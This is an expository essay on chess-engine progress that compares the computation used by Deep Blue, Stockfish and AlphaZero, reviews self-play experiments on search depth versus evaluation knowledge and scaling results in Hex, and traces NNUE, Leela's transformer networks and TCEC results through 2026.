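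These units are only roughly comparable. Deep Blue's chips did not execute instructions, and Hsu's number is an upper estimate of the instructions needed to imitate their circuits in software. Using Deep Blue's match average of 126 million positions a second instead of 200 million lowers its total to about 5 × 10¹². A general-purpose instruction may fetch data from memory or choose between two branches of a program, while nearly all of AlphaZero's operations are simple multiplications and additions in a fixed order. Far more of these fit on a chip, so each of AlphaZero's operations needed much less hardware. A difference of several hundred times in this table is probably meaningful despite these problems, but a difference of two or three times is not.

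The time-odds matches do not answer the hardware objection if computing power is measured by arithmetic. AlphaZero was already losing at odds of 30 to 1, and equalizing the two engines' arithmetic would have required odds of at least 450 to 1. At those odds, AlphaZero would have examined no more than about 130 positions a second. Whether such a match would be fairer depends on whether fairness means equal arithmetic or equally practical machines, which the published results cannot settle.

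Stockfish 8 was far stronger than Deep Blue, though it examined fewer positions and executed perhaps a twentieth to an eightieth as many instructions. Even if Hsu's figure is several times too high, faster hardware cannot account for the improvement. Most of it must have come from better software, both in choosing which lines to search and in evaluating the positions at the end of them.

### The cost of training

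AlphaZero's total above covers only the games against Stockfish. Before those games, 5,000 TPUs spent about nine hours generating practice games, in which AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. The 2017 preprint reports 44 million practice games and 40 milliseconds per search.

If each TPU produced one move every 40 milliseconds, the 5,000 TPUs made about four billion moves in nine hours. This is consistent with the number of games, since it averages about 92 plies per game, a normal length for chess. At 800 simulations per move and three billion operations per simulation, training involved about 3.2 × 10¹² simulations and nearly 10²² operations. Adjusting the network's weights took less than 1% as many operations, because the training procedure sampled only about three billion positions.

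Deep Blue could have examined 3.2 × 10¹² positions in about seven hours at its average speed. It would have taken nearly 40 years to do the same amount of arithmetic at 8 × 10¹² operations a second.

Training AlphaZero also took about as much arithmetic as 5,000 games in which it searches for three hours. Counting all of it toward the 1,000-game match would make AlphaZero's total about six times as large. But the trained network can play any number of games, so the training arithmetic per game shrinks as it plays more. Developing Deep Blue and Stockfish also took years of human work and, in Stockfish's case, automatic tuning. There is no obvious way to convert human work such as a grandmaster's advice into a number of operations.

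AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four of its nine hours of training, at least in games with one second per move. Though brief, this training took a very large amount of computation.

### Three readings of the result

In an editorial in the same issue of *Science* as the 2018 paper, Kasparov wrote that AlphaZero embodied the cliché "work smarter, not harder", because its superior understanding let it outclass Stockfish while calculating far fewer positions. He was pleased that it played in an open, active style like his own and gave less weight to material than he had expected of a machine.

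Kasparov's description fits the number of positions examined much better than the amount of computation, since AlphaZero did hundreds of times as much arithmetic as Stockfish. AlphaZero also examined many more positions than a person could. A graphic by Silver and colleagues shows a grandmaster searching hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a traditional engine tens of millions. The figures for the two machines correspond to about one second of thinking. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, so it could think about its first move for nine minutes and examine over 30 million positions.

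The time-odds results better support Kasparov's claim that AlphaZero used its arithmetic more intelligently, at least in comparison with Deep Blue. AlphaZero was level with Stockfish 8 at time odds somewhere between 10 and 30 to 1. At those odds, it did between about 0.75 and 2.25 times as much arithmetic as Deep Blue in the same period. By this estimate, AlphaZero with roughly Deep Blue's budget would have played about as well as Stockfish 8 and much better than Deep Blue. Stockfish, however, reached that level with far less arithmetic than either AlphaZero or Deep Blue used.

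Kasparov also remarked that AlphaZero plays more games against itself in a few hours than people have recorded in the history of chess. He presented this self-play as the way AlphaZero generates its own knowledge, but it also accounted for most of the computation. This extensive training allowed AlphaZero to search more selectively in its games against Stockfish.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote a commentary, *Mastering board games*, for the same issue. He mainly contrasted programs that people had largely engineered with a program that learned to play for itself. He thought AlphaZero had in effect closed a decades-long chapter of AI research, and that researchers should move on to harder kinds of games. His contrast is about where an engine's judgment comes from, so counting operations cannot refute it. Deep Blue's team spent most of a year improving an evaluation with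 8,000 features, and AlphaZero replaced that kind of work with about 10²² operations. It also used a single method for three games, whereas Deep Blue's team would have had to start again for each one.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues more broadly that general methods that can use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. The two main general methods are search and learning. He credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search and treats learning from self-play in Go and chess as another way to use massive computation, so on his account Deep Blue and AlphaZero are both examples of general methods succeeding through computation.

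AlphaZero's training fits this reading well, since its judgment came from trillions of simulations and almost none of it from human chess knowledge. Deep Blue fits less neatly because its team put so much of its effort into the evaluation function.

Stockfish 8 is the hardest of the three engines to reconcile with Sutton's argument. It relied heavily on human knowledge of chess and used the least arithmetic during play, yet it was much stronger than Deep Blue. Sutton could reply that he was describing what happens over decades, as computation becomes cheaper, and that AlphaZero did eventually beat Stockfish with a more general method. The 2018 match is one example of that pattern, but AlphaZero used several hundred times as much arithmetic as Stockfish, so the result doesn't establish which method would win with equal computation.

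## Experiments that changed search and judgment separately

AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in too many ways for a match between them to show how much each difference mattered. A cleaner experiment changes one thing about a single program. Chess programmers have run such tests since the early 1980s, usually by playing a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper.

### Belle against itself

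Ken Thompson pioneered the method with Belle. In his first test, versions of Belle that searched between three and eight plies played 20-game matches against the version one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 Elo points per ply. Thompson and Joe Condon then played every version from four to nine plies against every other, and the average gain was 217 points.

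Most people expected extra search to help less and less, so the nearly steady rise was a surprise. The second test showed signs of some flattening, most visibly above a rating of about 2000, but Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader. In 2005, Thompson recalled that rough calculations from the early 1980s had suggested a machine would compete for the world title at around 12 or 13 plies; Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies in 1997.

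Other programmers got similar results with their own programs, as Heinz's survey shows:

| Year | Program | Deepest version (plies) | Games per match | Average gain per ply (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 9 | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 9 | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 9 | 80 | About 200 |

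The agreement is reassuring, but the individual matches were far too short. The five-ply Belle scored 14.5 out of 20, which puts its true rating lead anywhere from about 20 to 430 points at 95% confidence. Heinz reanalysed all of these experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure a difference in strength reliably. The averages are steadier than the single matches, but the data cannot show whether the seventh ply was worth less than the sixth, which is what people wanted to know.

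### What a doubling of speed is worth

The figures per ply can be turned into a price for speed. If the deeper version scores 80%, the Elo formula gives it a lead of 241 points. Suppose the extra ply takes five times as much computation. Five is 2 to the power 2.32, so one ply costs 2.32 doublings of speed, and each doubling is worth

241 / 2.32 ≈ 104 Elo points.

If each extra ply takes six times as much computation, as it did for Deep Blue, the gain is 93 points per doubling. Gains were somewhat larger for two programs tested by varying speed or thinking time instead of depth. Zugzwang, which ran on many processors, gained 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, and TechMate, which ran on home computers, gained 156.

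Self-play probably inflates all these numbers. The two versions share an evaluation function, so they misjudge the same kinds of position and differ only in how far they calculate. As a result, an extra ply decides most of the games. Against a different opponent, many games are decided by something that one more ply would not reveal, such as a pawn structure that the program has misjudged. Silver and colleagues gave a similar warning about games between versions of AlphaGo.

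Results against people suggest a lower figure. Thompson put Belle's rating at about 2300 when it searched eight plies. Deep Blue searched about four plies deeper and performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, a gain of less than 150 points per ply, and some of that must have come from its better evaluation and its long forcing lines. This is only a rough check, because Deep Blue's figure rests on six games and rating points are harder to gain near the top of the human scale. Heinz considers the size of the inflation unresolved, but he still thinks self-play is the best available way to study search and knowledge, because everything else about the program stays the same.

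### Hitech without its knowledge

Belle's tests changed only the amount of search, but testing whether search and judgment are substitutes or complements requires changing both. In 1990, Hans Berliner and his colleagues did this by comparing Hitech, a chess machine they had built, with Lotech, a version with most of the chess knowledge removed. They tested each at six search depths, from four to nine plies. Each of the twelve versions played 16 games against each of the others, for a total of 1,056 games.

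On average, each extra ply added 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Lotech, which had less knowledge, gained more from search, as it would if search and knowledge were substitutes. If both programs searched nine plies instead of four, Lotech's disadvantage would shrink by about 185 points. In a real game, Hitech's knowledge also takes time to apply, which Lotech could use to search deeper.

This was the right experiment, but it was too small for its purpose. Each match had only 16 games, one crucial result was an estimate, and another looked like an anomaly. In a newsgroup discussion with Jouni Uski and others, Andreas Junghanns, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said he would not draw any conclusions from it. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, remembered the opposite result, with Hitech gaining more than Lotech from the deepest search, though he did not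 have the paper in front of him.

The direction also conflicts with the AlphaGo ratings, where search added more to the program with the better network. Neither comparison is strong enough evidence to reject the other, and they could both be right because they concern different games and search methods.

### The trade-off graph

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) approached the question more generally in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*. Like Shannon, they started from the extremes of perfect knowledge and exhaustive search, and they placed real programs between the two.

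This trade-off can be drawn as a graph with search on one axis and knowledge on the other, where each curve joins the combinations that play equally well. The slope of a curve shows how much search a given gain in knowledge replaces. A small improvement in evaluation may replace a lot of search in a program with little knowledge, but very little in a program that already has a lot. The rate can therefore differ at every point on the curve, and a rate measured in one program may not apply to another.

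Junghanns and Schaeffer revised the earlier version of this graph and supported their own with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a new measure called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that always gives the right answer, so a noisy one is sometimes wrong. Such a measure concerns how reliable a program's decisions are, whereas an Elo rating depends only on who wins.

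Published results for chess showed strength rising in a straight line with search depth, which seemed to contradict Junghanns and Schaeffer's graph. They argued that these results were misleading and came from peculiarities of chess and chess programs. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997), a companion paper, gave the main reason. Each additional ply clearly brought less benefit in Othello and checkers. The paper argued that the same was true in chess, but that programs searching nine plies or less made so many errors that the effect did not show in the scores.

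A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first serious error decides a game. A shallow program makes such an error on 10% of its moves, and a program one ply deeper on 2.5%. The shallow program is four times as likely to err first, so the deeper one wins about 80% of the games. If two much better programs have error rates of 2% and 0.5%, the ratio is still four to one, so the deeper program again wins about 80% of games that last long enough for an error to occur. The extra ply improved 7.5% of the moves in the first case and only 1.5% in the second, but the Elo difference is the same. According to Heinz, the Alberta researchers did blame high error rates, along with the unusual length of self-play games, which gives the weaker side more chances to go wrong.

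Whether returns diminish depends partly on the unit of measurement. Junghanns reported in the newsgroup that his group found statistically significant diminishing returns with other measures, but could not reach that conclusion from the same data using winning percentages or Elo. The unit also matters when testing whether search and judgment are substitutes or complements, because the test compares the size of two gains. Comparing Elo gains could give the opposite answer from comparing error rates.

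Junghanns concluded that the worse a program's knowledge is, the more it benefits from search and the later diminishing returns appear. By this reasoning, if putting Deep Blue's evaluation on a chip had limited its knowledge, it stood to gain more from searching deeper than a more knowledgeable program would at the same depth.

### More positions and more games

In a go-deep experiment, a program searches the same position to greater and greater depths, and the experimenter records how often its preferred move changes. Guid and Bratko (2007) did this with three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search depends on the quality of the program's evaluation function, how good the position is for either side and, to some extent, the phase of the game and the number of pieces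 left.

Go-deep results can be hard to interpret because they show how often deeper search changes a program's move, but not how much the change matters. Hyatt and the computer scientist Monty Newborn ran Crafty on 347 positions and found that it still changed its move on about 15–17% of them with each new ply between 9 and 14. Heinz got a rate of about 15% with his own program, even at 16 plies. These rates don't establish a steady benefit from search, since a new move may be only slightly better than the old one, or no better at all.

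Heinz therefore returned to self-play, with enough games to test one program for diminishing returns. He estimated that detecting them with 95% confidence would take at least 1,000 games per match. In a match of that length, a score of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 215 to 269 rating points. He chose Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and played seven matches in which one copy searched a ply deeper than the other, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. To check that the opening positions were fair, he also played 2,500 games between identical eight-ply copies, and White scored 51.4%. He played 17,150 games in all.

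Heinz found diminishing returns from deeper search with 95% confidence. As both copies of Fritz searched deeper, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The extra ply still helped at every level. The shift from wins to draws could mean that the shallower copy was making fewer serious mistakes, or that mistakes of a given size matter less in a game that is easy to draw. Fritz kept its usual selective search, so "twelve plies" refers to nominal depth, not a full-width search.

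In checkers, the evidence for diminishing returns came from Chinook, a program by Schaeffer's group that held the world man-machine title. In a computer-chess forum post, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) objected that the matches had only 40 games each, which left an error of five or six percentage points, and calculated that the results were not statistically significant. But he had repeated the experiment himself, and the conclusion seemed correct to him.

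### Modern engines at the speed of old computers

Much longer curves are now available because modern engines can play thousands of fast games. In one experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of the early 2010s, each version examined twice as many positions per move as its opponent:

| Positions per move | Elo gain over half as many | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 32,000 | 208 | 77% |
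| 256,000 | 136 | 69% |
| 1,024,000 | 115 | 66% |
| 4,096,000 | 79 | 61% |

On this curve, doubling the number of positions searched per move adds 100 points only between one and two million positions. The gain is 300 points at the low end of the curve and less than 100 at the high end. Houdini gained 1,920 points over all eleven doublings in the experiment.

A similar test in 2021 used Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat. The experimenter played it against itself with 90 seconds on one side's clock and 45 on the other's, then kept halving the time to measure how much strength the engine lost each time. The first halving weakened it by only 14 points, although 100 games are too few to measure such a small difference precisely. When the time became very short, the losses were much larger, as they had been with Houdini.

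The gain from a doubling fell below 70 points at about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8, and above four million for the older and weaker Houdini 3. Belle examined nearly 29 million positions in three minutes and was still gaining roughly 90 points per doubling on average. Returns fell earlier for better engines, as Junghanns had predicted, which gives some support to the view that search and judgment are substitutes. But better engines also draw more of their games against themselves, and that alone would flatten their curves.

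The Stockfish test was also meant to separate progress in chess software from progress in hardware. The experimenter matched each number of positions per move to the computers that could have searched that many in a normal tournament game. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 under modern tournament conditions. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a PC processor from Deep Blue's time, it would still have had about 3000. He estimated that it would have dropped to Kasparov's level only on a 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 chip, which was already on sale in 1994.

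Stockfish 8 searched 127,000 positions a second on a 500 MHz Pentium III. If speed is proportional to clock rate, it would have searched about 76,000 a second on the Pentium II, roughly 1/1,650 of Deep Blue's speed. An ordinary PC of 1997 could therefore have played at least as well as Deep Blue with the right software. The experimenter estimated that chess software lagged about ten years behind what the hardware allowed, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation.

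The exact ratings are doubtful because he added up many self-play results and started from a rating measured against other engines. But if self-play exaggerates the effect of speed, the slowed Stockfish's true strength was above 3000, which makes the case for software stronger. A more serious limitation is that the test cannot separate Stockfish's better evaluation from its better choice of lines to skip. Fast computers also helped improve the software by automatically tuning its weights.

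A modern engine slowed to 1997 speed loses a few hundred rating points, but speeding up an old engine to match a modern one could take far more than the same factor, because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last. At 14 points per doubling, an engine would need to run about 140 times as fast to gain 100 points.

### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

In all these tests, people programmed the engine's judgment, and nobody could measure how much judgment the engine had. This is easier to measure in a self-taught engine, because its judgment comes from training, which can be counted in arithmetic operations. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) counted both training and search this way and measured how much of one could replace a given amount of the other.

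Jones chose Hex, a game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. The players take turns placing a stone, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. There are no draws, and the board can be any size. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on all of them, which gave him a fixed reference point that chess and Go lack. He set the rating of perfect play to zero, so all weaker players have negative ratings.

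Jones trained about 200 agents by AlphaZero's method. Their networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 copies of the agents at intervals during training and played the copies against one another, with 1,024 games for each pairing. Every agent searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in these games. The best agents matched MoHex.

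For each board size, he then took the highest rating any agent had reached with a given amount of training computation. The ratings follow the same S-shape on every board when plotted against the logarithm of the computation. They stay flat at first, while the agents play no better than at random, then rise in a nearly straight line and level off at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times as much training computation adds about 500 Elo points. Each increase of one in board width multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. The curves from small boards also predicted those from larger boards well.

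A gain of 500 Elo points for ten times the computation is about 150 points per doubling. Jones describes this as an agent with twice the computation winning roughly two-thirds of the time, and he compares it with a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent has two-thirds of the total, and so wins with probability 2/3. This game gives exactly 400 Elo points for a factor of ten, a little less than Jones measured. He treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence.

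Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in a small extra experiment on the 9 × 9 board. He took the saved agents and varied how much they searched during play, from 1 position per move to 512. More search made them considerably stronger, again along an S-shaped curve. He then looked for combinations of training and search that gave the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, down to the minimum search of a single position.

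With ten times more training of a network the same size, an agent that searches 512 positions per move would need to search only about 34 to play equally well. With a hundred times more, it would need two or three. The full range of search sizes that Jones tested is therefore equivalent to a little more than two tenfold increases in training.

Jones had expected a small amount of computation during play to replace a much larger amount in training, and the near-even rate surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions it might meet. However, training happens only once, while search is repeated on every move. If the extra training raises the total from 10¹⁶ operations to 10¹⁷, near the top of Jones's range, and saves 478 positions per move at 500,000 operations each, the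 agent would have to play almost 400 million moves before the savings matched the extra training. An agent that plays only a few games would therefore use far less computation by searching more than by training more.

### How far the Hex result reaches

The result shows that an agent can exchange training for search, but training and search could still be either substitutes or complements. If ten times more training adds 500 points and replaces a fifteenfold increase in search, the larger search must also be worth about 500 points. On the straight part of the curve, the two gains could simply add up. Extra search would then help a well-trained agent as much as a poorly trained one, and the two would be neither substitutes nor complements. Near perfect play, a well-trained agent has little left to gain from search, so training and search would look like substitutes. At the bottom of the curve,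 where a weak network gets little from a small search, they would look like complements. This reading goes further than Jones does, but it could explain why experiments at different levels of strength disagree.

There are other reasons for caution. Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in one game on one board size, and the game had simple rules that his agents could learn to play perfectly. His networks were tiny. One with about 500,000 weights was enough for perfect play on the 9 × 9 board, while AlphaGo Zero's larger network had roughly 46 million. A search of 512 positions is also very small next to AlphaZero's 60,000 a second. The agents learned from their own 64-position searches, so the training he traded for search consisted largely of earlier search.

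*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses one of Jones's curves, for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. Because that network always trained with a 64-position search, all the differences along the curve come from search during play. A formula fitted to part of the curve predicted the rest accurately. This suggests that the returns from search are regular, but the reanalysis uses the same Hex data, so it is not an independent replication.

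Evidence from other games mostly concerns training. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two small games about making rows of pieces. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the results, reporting that playing strength again rose predictably with training computation and network size. This supports the first half of Jones's findings in two more games, but does not show how much extra search can make up for less training.

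Neumann and Gros also compared their curves with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which fell well below the best strength the curves predicted for their training. If the same law held in Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same computation by using networks up to a hundred times larger and stopping earlier. Neumann and Gros warn that the law may not hold, because those games are much bigger. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, which can be critical when the time for a move is limited. With a network a hundred times larger, AlphaZero would have time for perhaps 600 positions a second instead of 60,000, so its judgment would have to improve enough to make up for the lost search.

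## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero since 2018

Chess programmers have had to weigh better judgment against lost speed ever since AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network, which cut the engine's speed by about half. Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero's open-source successor, switched to networks that need several times as much arithmetic per position as AlphaZero's. Both engines became much stronger, and Stockfish has won most of the matches between them.

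### An open copy of AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers pooled their computers to reproduce it as Leela Chess Zero. According to Maharaj and colleagues, Leela uses mostly the same search and evaluation methods as AlphaZero. Its developers made some changes to the network and let the engine look up perfect play in endgames with few pieces, as Stockfish does. Maharaj and colleagues judged in 2021 that Leela had far surpassed AlphaZero, though nobody outside DeepMind could check this with a match.

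Leela soon reached the TCEC superfinal, a 100-game match between the season's two best engines. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the result of that match, which ended in February 2019, as 10 wins for Stockfish, 9 for Leela and 81 draws. Leela then won seasons 15 and 17, the only seasons since that match that Stockfish has not won.

Leela also beat Stockfish 106–94 in Chess.com's engine championship, as *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports. Of the 200 games, 26 had a winner, so Leela must have won 19 and lost 7. If the engines had been equally strong, Leela would have done at least this well in the decisive games only about 1.4% of the time. The match is good evidence that Leela was stronger under those conditions, but the score corresponds to a lead of only about 21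 rating points.

Stockfish regained the TCEC title in July 2020, winning 53.5–46.5. It was still using its hand-written evaluation, so it had caught up with Leela without a neural network.

### How NNUE works

In 2018, Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a neural network for shogi that was fast enough to use inside an alpha-beta search. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters in reverse order. Successive positions in a search usually differ by only one move, so the network can reuse part of its previous calculation.

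1. Inputs. Each input records whether a king and one other piece stand on two particular squares. For example, one input is 1 if Black's king is on g8 and a black rook is on f8, and 0 otherwise. A king can stand on 64 squares, and each of the ten other kinds of piece (five for each colour) can also stand on 64. This gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 possible inputs for each king. At most 30 of them are 1 at any time, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.
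2. First layer. Every input has its own list of weights. The program adds together the lists for the inputs that are 1 and ignores the rest.
3. Update. When the rook leaves f8, one input changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts one list from the stored total and adds another, instead of adding up to 30 lists again. A capture takes one more subtraction. When a king moves, all the inputs for that king change, so the program has to recalculate its total.
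4. Later layers. A few small layers turn the totals for the two kings into a single score. The program must run these layers in full for every position, but they are small enough for an ordinary processor.

Linking every piece to a king lets the network learn that a rook can be worth more near an exposed king. Deep Blue's designers had written a rule for this by hand.

### Half the speed and ninety points stronger

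Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version could examine more than 50 million positions a second, about half the earlier speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two large tests against the version with the hand-written evaluation:

| Time per game | Processor threads | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
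|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

Both versions had the same time, so the gain already reflects the lost speed. With so little time, the single-threaded version probably examined fewer than half a million positions per move. At that level, Stockfish 8 had lost at least 70 points when its search was halved. If both versions had examined the same number of positions, the network might therefore have added 160 points or more.

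These tests also show better than the small match between Hitech and Lotech whether search and judgment are substitutes or complements. They compare crude and good judgment with a little search and again with up to 16 times as much (twice the time on eight times as many threads). The network should have helped less in the longer games if the two were substitutes, and more if they were complements. Its gain was 3.3 Elo points smaller in the longer games, barely more than the margin of error, so the Elo benefits of search and judgment were close to additive.

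However, draws rose from 45% of the games to 61%, which pulls scores towards 50%. Among the games that had a winner, the version with the network won 74% in the shorter test and 83% in the longer one. By this measure, extra search made the better judgment more useful, as it would if search and judgment were complements. Junghanns had similarly found that diminishing returns appeared or disappeared depending on the unit of measurement. The draw rate makes the Elo figures hard to interpret, but winning a larger share of the decisive games does not prove that search and judgment are complements either.

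Stockfish initially used the network for only some positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a change later that month limited it to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material. The hand-written formula evaluated the rest, which made the engine up to 10% faster and gained about 20 points. Deep Blue had saved time in much the same way, by giving lopsided positions only a quick evaluation.

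Stockfish 12 was the first official release with the network. The Stockfish project reported that version 12 would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines switching colours.

### Learning from Stockfish, then from Leela

The network's first training examples came from Stockfish's own searches. The developers had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth, recorded the resulting scores, and trained the network to predict each score from the position alone. Maharaj and colleagues describe the network as a kind of search-depth multiplier, because its evaluation at the end of a line approximates what a further search would have found.

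AlphaGo Zero had also learned from its own searches, but its network started with random weights. The searches that first trained Stockfish's network used the hand-written evaluation, so the network indirectly learned from human chess knowledge.

Stockfish's developers later turned to Leela for training data. They say the training process for version 18 could use over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For version 19, the current release, they report using hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

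This transferred some of Leela's judgment to Stockfish. Leela's large network had learned from searches in self-play games, and Stockfish's much smaller network learned to reproduce the larger network's scores, a process called distillation. The small network cannot hold everything the large one has learned, but it runs fast enough for alpha-beta search.

A large Leela network needs several billion operations to score one position, so scoring 100 billion positions would take roughly 10²¹ operations. AlphaZero's entire training took nearly 10²². Stockfish can evaluate positions with little computation during a game partly because Leela has already done this scoring.

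Leela has borrowed less from Stockfish. It uses endgame tables, a standard tool of traditional engines, but it still learns its evaluation from self-play and searches the way AlphaZero did.

### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Lichess' *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which says that by 2023 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points behind the neural network, and that the developers removed it from the code that August. The gap had been about 90 points in 2020.

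Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula. According to the Stockfish project, this version also had a second, smaller network for quickly evaluating easier positions, as the formula had done. The developers dropped the smaller network in version 19 because it evaluated some positions poorly.

People still contribute chess knowledge to Stockfish by choosing the network's inputs, though they no longer write down what a position is worth. In version 18, the developers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they removed redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. The network learns how much these inputs matter.

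### Leela switches to transformers

AlphaZero's network was convolutional, so each layer combined a square only with its eight neighbours. Information about a bishop in one corner needed seven layers to reach the opposite corner, although the bishop could get there in one move.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to connect distant squares directly. The network treats each of the 64 squares as one item. In every layer, it calculates how relevant each square is to every other square, then updates its description of each square with an average of information from the whole board, weighted by relevance. Several of these comparisons, known as attention heads, run in parallel in each layer. Many of the heads learned to follow the moves of a particular piece. For example, one gives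 most weight to squares a knight's move away, and another to squares on a bishop's diagonals.

A transformer also needs information about where the squares are. Language models often weaken the connection between items that are far apart, which would be a mistake for opposite corners on a bishop's diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers tested three alternatives on a network with about six million weights:

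| How the network represents location | Accuracy in predicting moves |
|---|---|
| A learned label for each square | 57.4% |
| A learned adjustment for each distance and direction | 58.2% |
| Separate learned values for each pair of squares | 59.3% |

The best method added 1.8 percentage points over the simplest one, with little extra computation. Doubling the size of the network would have added about 1.5 points.

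In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) went further by letting these connections change with the position. One attention head covers a wide range of piece moves early in the game and concentrates on king moves near the end. They also compared this design with an earlier convolutional network inside the full Leela engine. The two networks had 191 million and 195 million weights.

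The transformer made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger at all three time limits tested. It needed 7.6 billion operations per position, against 12.5 billion for the convolutional network. Leela therefore gained better judgment without giving up speed, and some of the gain may have come from searching more positions. For comparison, Monroe and colleagues note that 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, added about 46 points.

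Making a network larger increases the arithmetic needed for each position. Monroe and Chalmers put AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations per position, probably counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Their own largest network, with 243 million weights, needs 12.8 billion, and their smallest needs 0.2 billion. If arithmetic alone determined speed, an engine using their largest network would examine about a seventh as many positions as one using AlphaZero's, and an engine using their smallest would examine about 60 times as many as one using their largest.

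### Positions that search did not resolve

Two games between Leela and Stockfish show what this more compute-intensive judgment can add. In one, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and gave itself a score of +7. For more than 100 moves its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw. Without search, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its move probability on the only move that held the draw.

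A fortress is difficult for a search because nothing decisive happens within the search horizon. The side with extra material can shuffle its pieces indefinitely without losing that material, so every line seems to end in a good position for that side.

In the other game, Leela advanced a pawn to trap a white rook that stood directly in front of one of White's own pawns. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but did not evaluate its own position as worse until several moves later. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that helped to trap the rook, their network's probability for Leela's move fell from 37% to about 5%, so the higher probability had evidently depended on the trap.

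Monroe and Chalmers chose these examples to illustrate their network's strengths, so they are weak evidence of how often such positions occur. Stockfish's developers have also worked on the problem and report that version 18 evaluates fortresses much better, partly because it adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search.

### The championship results

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since 2020, according to Chessdom's table:

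| Season | Final ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | July 2020 | Leela | 23, 61, 16 | 53.5 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Leela | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14, 78, 8 | 53 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 56 |
| 22 | April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28, 63, 9 | 59.5 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Leela | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5 |
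| 24 | April 2023 | Leela | 20, 64, 16 | 52 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52 |
| 26 | June 2024 | Leela | 31, 52, 17 | 57 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59 |

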